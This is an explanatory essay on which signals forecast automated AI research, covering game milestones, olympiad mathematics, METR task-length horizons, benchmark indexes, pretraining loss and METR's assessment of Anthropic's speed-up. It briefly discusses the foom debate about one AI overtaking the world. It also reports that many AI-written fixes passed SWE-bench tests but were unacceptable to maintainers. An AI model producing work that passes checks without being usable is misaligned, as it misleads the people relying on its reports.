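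Raileanu's team tested more directly whether skill transfers to new problems. Its DiscoBench program can generate more than 400 million different AI research tasks, such as improving a network's design or the procedure that trains it. Agents trained on more tasks, and on more varied ones, did better on problems they had never seen. This fits the finding from GameSmith that variety matters more than the amount of practice. It also gives machine-learning research some of the practice that games provide. The unseen problems were still scored automatically, though, so the skill transferred from one set of verifiable tasks to another.

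An agent trained on DiscoBench could attempt the kind of question that Kirgis and colleagues set, with the original authors as judges. Kirgis and colleagues already plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. Higher marks would show that agents had become better at open-ended research. To show that practice on verifiable tasks was the reason, the trained agent would have to be compared with an otherwise identical one that had not had the extra training.

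## Which signals should forecasters treat as leading indicators of automated research?

People drew conclusions about machine thought from games long before machines could play them properly. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Earlier forecasts from games

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A chess player can't check every line of play and must judge which ones deserve attention. They thought a program that could do this would have solved much of the general problem of thinking. In the same year Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and discover and prove an important new theorem.

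Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, 29 years after the deadline. Seven months earlier, a program at Argonne National Laboratory had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Deep Blue searched chess positions very quickly, while Argonne's program combined equations mechanically until it derived the one it needed, and neither program could do the other's task. They had almost nothing in common, so the timing is little evidence that chess and research ability go together. Newell, Shaw and Simon probably went wrong by assuming that a machine would have to play chess roughly as people do.

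The next well-documented forecast concerns AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that, like its successor AlphaZero, learned without human games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that one AI system might improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the program as evidence for his side. It had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, using one simple network from one laboratory. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than humans. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but he thought progress would have looked slower and more piecemeal if Hanson were right.

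Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or a fast way to sort a list. Such tools are superhuman at what they do, but he thought broad abilities come from complicated combinations of many tools, so one more was little evidence either way. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Yudkowsky's view of simple methods has held up better than Hanson's view, and Hanson's estimate of centuries looks far too long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that beat many specialised programs with an off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers today use a variety of methods mostly to harness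 the intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a program to predict a very large body of data.

Yudkowsky's conclusion from Go that accumulated human knowledge matters little did not hold for research. The language models that made the discoveries of 2026 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. No single laboratory has pulled far ahead either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both produced major proofs. Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was not the last tool anyone would need. A forecaster in 2017 could have learned from AlphaGo Zero that progress can be sudden, but not when machines would start doing research or what kind of system would do it.

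### What makes an indicator useful

A leading indicator has to change before the outcome does, preferably early enough for someone to act. It should have a causal link to research, because a correlation without one can break down when developers change how they train their models. It should also be hard to game, meaning that a company can't easily raise the number without improving the underlying ability.

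The remaining criterion is the easiest to neglect. An indicator should be much more likely to appear in a future where automated research arrives soon than in one where it arrives late. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(fast | signal) = P(signal | fast) × P(fast) / [P(signal | fast) × P(fast) + P(signal | slow) × P(slow)]

In an illustration with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that research will be largely automated within a few years. An AI then wins at another famous game. The forecaster thinks this win had a 90% probability if research will soon be largely automated and a 75% probability if it won't, because companies would have trained a program for the game in either case.

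0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.78 = 23%

The forecast barely changes. Suppose the news is instead a sharp rise in the length of research tasks that AI can finish, which has a probability of 0.6 in the fast future and 0.15 in the slow one.

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

The rise in task length was four times as likely in the fast future as in the slow one, while the game victory was only 1.2 times as likely. In both futures, the rise in task length was less likely than the game victory.

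The absence of a weak signal can still be informative. Failure at the game has a probability of 0.1 in the fast future and 0.25 in the slow one, so if no AI could win, the probability of the fast future would fall from 20% to 9%. This may be the best remaining use of games in forecasting, although language models' poor chess in early 2026 shows that failures can also mislead.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signals as strong as the rise in task length would take the forecast from 20% to 80%. If the second signal always accompanies the first because both measure general capability, the forecast should stay at the 50% reached after the first.

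The table applies the four criteria to seven signals.

| Signal | Moves first? | Causal link to research? | Separates fast from slow? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game victories | Yes, but by anything up to decades | Weak | Hardly | No, a company can train for a particular game |
| Contest mathematics | Yes, by one to two years so far | Fairly strong for mathematics | It did, but the best models now score too well | Fairly, because the problems are new each year |
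| Solved open problems | No for mathematics, perhaps for other fields | Direct | Yes | Yes when a machine checks the proof, though failures go unreported |
| Length of tasks AI can finish | Yes | Fairly strong, since research takes sustained work | Yes, while testers have enough long tasks | Partly |
| Research-engineering benchmarks | Yes | Strong for AI research | Less as scores approach the maximum | Partly, because code can pass tests and still be unusable |
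| Pretraining loss | Yes, before a model's release | Strong but incomplete | Perhaps | Not if companies face penalties based on it |
| Measured research speed-up | No, it records automation under way | Direct | Yes | Only if outsiders can see the data |

### From contests to open problems

The dates of the mathematical results give a rough estimate of how long success in a contest precedes success in research. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold in July 2025. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, 22 months after silver and ten months after gold. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, 16 months after gold.

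The true lag could be longer than ten months, because the olympiad takes place only once a year. A system good enough for gold might have existed in October 2024, for example, but had no olympiad to enter until the following year. If the ability arrived between the two contests, the lag to the first famous open problem was between 10 and 22 months.

This estimate applies only to general language models and famous conjectures. AlphaTensor found its matrix multiplication algorithms in October 2022, 21 months before any AI system won an olympiad medal, so a specialised system can make a discovery without first succeeding at contest mathematics. The estimate also comes from a single case, so nobody can say how much the lag varies.

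Wins at games give no comparable estimate of when research results will follow. The unit distance result came 29 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov and about ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. A forecaster who used either gap to predict the other would have been wrong by almost two decades.

Contest mathematics worked better as a signal, probably because olympiad problems and open problems both require proofs, which a language model can attempt with the same skills. The lag between contest success and research success may not carry over to a subject such as biology, where even a model that answers every quiz question correctly may need experiments that take weeks because cells grow slowly.

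### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein explains how to read the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which means that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long, not that it works for that long itself.

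To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of five hours and β equal to 1, a model would succeed on 50% of five-hour tasks, 20% of twenty-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take an hour and a quarter. A horizon of several hours is therefore compatible with frequent failures on shorter work.

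METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is about threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that they have doubled about every three and a half months on more recent models, which is more than tenfold growth a year. A three-month research project takes about 520 working hours, nearly seven doublings beyond the horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Models would reach a 520-hour horizon around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and in late 2029 at the slower rate.

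METR had written in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that AI agents might match human researchers at challenging months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. Either of these dates would fall well within that decade, but a 50% chance of finishing a long software task is a lower standard than matching a researcher.

The length of tasks AI can complete is one of the better leading indicators because research requires sustained work, and because fast and slow progress imply very different task lengths. Its main weakness is that evaluators have to time human experts on the same tasks, which for 520-hour tasks would mean paying people for months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The indicator may become unreliable just as task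 lengths approach that of a research project.

Automatic scoring is another weakness. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, a collection of its shorter research updates, that about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. A forecaster who counted only passed tests would overestimate how much useful work the agents had done. The same caution applies to research-engineering benchmarks such as RE-Bench, though these are closer to the work that would have to be automated.

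### Combining benchmarks into an early warning

A single benchmark gives useful readings for only a short time. At first every model fails, and soon afterwards every model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, deal with this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

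score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose s is 1 and two models are 3 and 5 units above the difficulty of an easy benchmark. They score 95% and 99% on it, which looks like a minor difference, but 27% and 73% on a benchmark four units harder. Ho and colleagues fitted around 40 benchmarks together to place about 200 models on one scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Researchers also tested whether the scale could warn of AI systems speeding up their own development. In simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. That would be excellent warning, but the simulations contained a single clean change of speed, and real data are messier. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's task lengths also sped up, but by only 40% and about six months later.

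In another analysis, however, Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not trained their models for such tight conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on other measures came from what companies chose to train on, which a forecaster who looked at only one kind of benchmark could easily have missed.

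### Pretraining loss

A language model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th of N tokens that actually come next, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

For example, if the model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss would be 0.60. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e^L, or 1.83 in this example, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.83 equally likely tokens.

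Loss is attractive as an indicator because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it months before releasing a model. A causal link between lower loss and research ability is also plausible, because a model has to capture something of how proofs and programs work to predict their next lines well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

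In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. That drop would take about eleven months at the old rate but under seven weeks at the new one. A forecaster who accepts his view needs to know which rate will continue.

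In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong commenter doubts that the faster rate reflects AI speeding up research. The commenter suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If this explanation is right, the faster rate comes largely from a backlog of research and should fall once OpenAI has used it up.

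Loss and capability can also move separately. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would not reflect that difference.

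Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he objects to basing limits on loss. He argues that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that a company held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

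Kaplan's concerns about gaming and incentives apply mainly if a company faces consequences based on its model's loss. A company has little reason to distort a number that outsiders only watch, so loss could work better as an indicator than as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which is a problem for both uses.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. The second then looks misleadingly better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, provided both companies tested their models on the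 same text.

### Measuring the speed-up itself

The most direct signal is how much AI is speeding up research, and surveying staff is the easiest way to measure it but probably the worst. In July 2026, a note by METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in a METR study, though both sources had advised great caution. In one Anthropic survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. If two more had agreed, the share would have risen by 11 percentage points. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that people are poorly calibrated about such things.

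Counting code gives a firmer number but measures the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code, and nobody supposes that they were doing eight times as much research. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to convert one into the other. Let g be the speed-up in coding per hour, β the weight of coding in a researcher's output, and σ how easily coding can substitute for other work. The researcher's overall uplift U and the increase in code M are

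U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

If coding has half the weight and M is 8, the uplift is about 2.7 when σ is 0.5, 2.8 when σ is 1 (taking the limit of the formula) and 2.9 when σ is 2. Nobody knows the value of σ, but it hardly affects the uplift here. Coding's weight, β, matters much more. If it were a third instead of half, the uplift at σ = 1 would be 2.0. The model also assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which may be too optimistic.

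METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

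Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

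*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. But it also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". AI research was therefore faster but still directed by people, so it was not yet automated by the definition used here.

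Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outside forecasters therefore have to treat the conclusion as expert testimony, and they have reasons both to trust and to doubt it. METR accepted no payment, disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. It also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

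The redactions matter because a company may describe its own speed-up cautiously. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. METR calculated from that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

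A measured speed-up, like a solved open problem, shows that automation is already under way. It can still predict further automation, because faster AI research may produce models that take over more of the work, but it gives less warning than task length or pretraining loss.

### Why forecasters disagree

People have drawn very different forecasts from the same numbers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, gives that assessment a great deal of weight in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She argues that a doubling of overall progress must mean a much larger speed-up for researchers.

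Cotra starts with two sources of progress in AI capabilities, more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If progress doubles while the contribution from compute stays the same, the contribution from algorithms must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in algorithms depends on the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times as much labour. Cotra is unsure of the threefold figure, so she gives a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

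Each step multiplies the uncertainty from the previous step. If the true acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2, under the same assumptions, algorithms would have to progress 1.6 times as fast and labour rise about 2.6 times. The labour estimate therefore depends heavily on the acceleration figure, whose best supporting evidence is redacted.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly, because he already believed what the companies had been saying about their internal progress. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of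 that year. In February 2026, before most of this evidence existed, Kwa used a simple model, listed among METR's notes, to estimate that AI development would be 99% automated around 2032.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also looks at signals outside the laboratory. It reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

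A similar effect may explain part of METR's finding. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic's doubling could come more from the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning than from AI's help with research. METR saw private evidence against non-AI explanations, but it also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the start of the acceleration.

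These explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. If AI's contribution compounds, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating. If Anthropic has gone through the same single change as OpenAI, its progress should stay at about twice the old rate. If OpenAI's fall in loss came from a backlog of delayed work, that fall should slow even as AI takes over more of the company's research.
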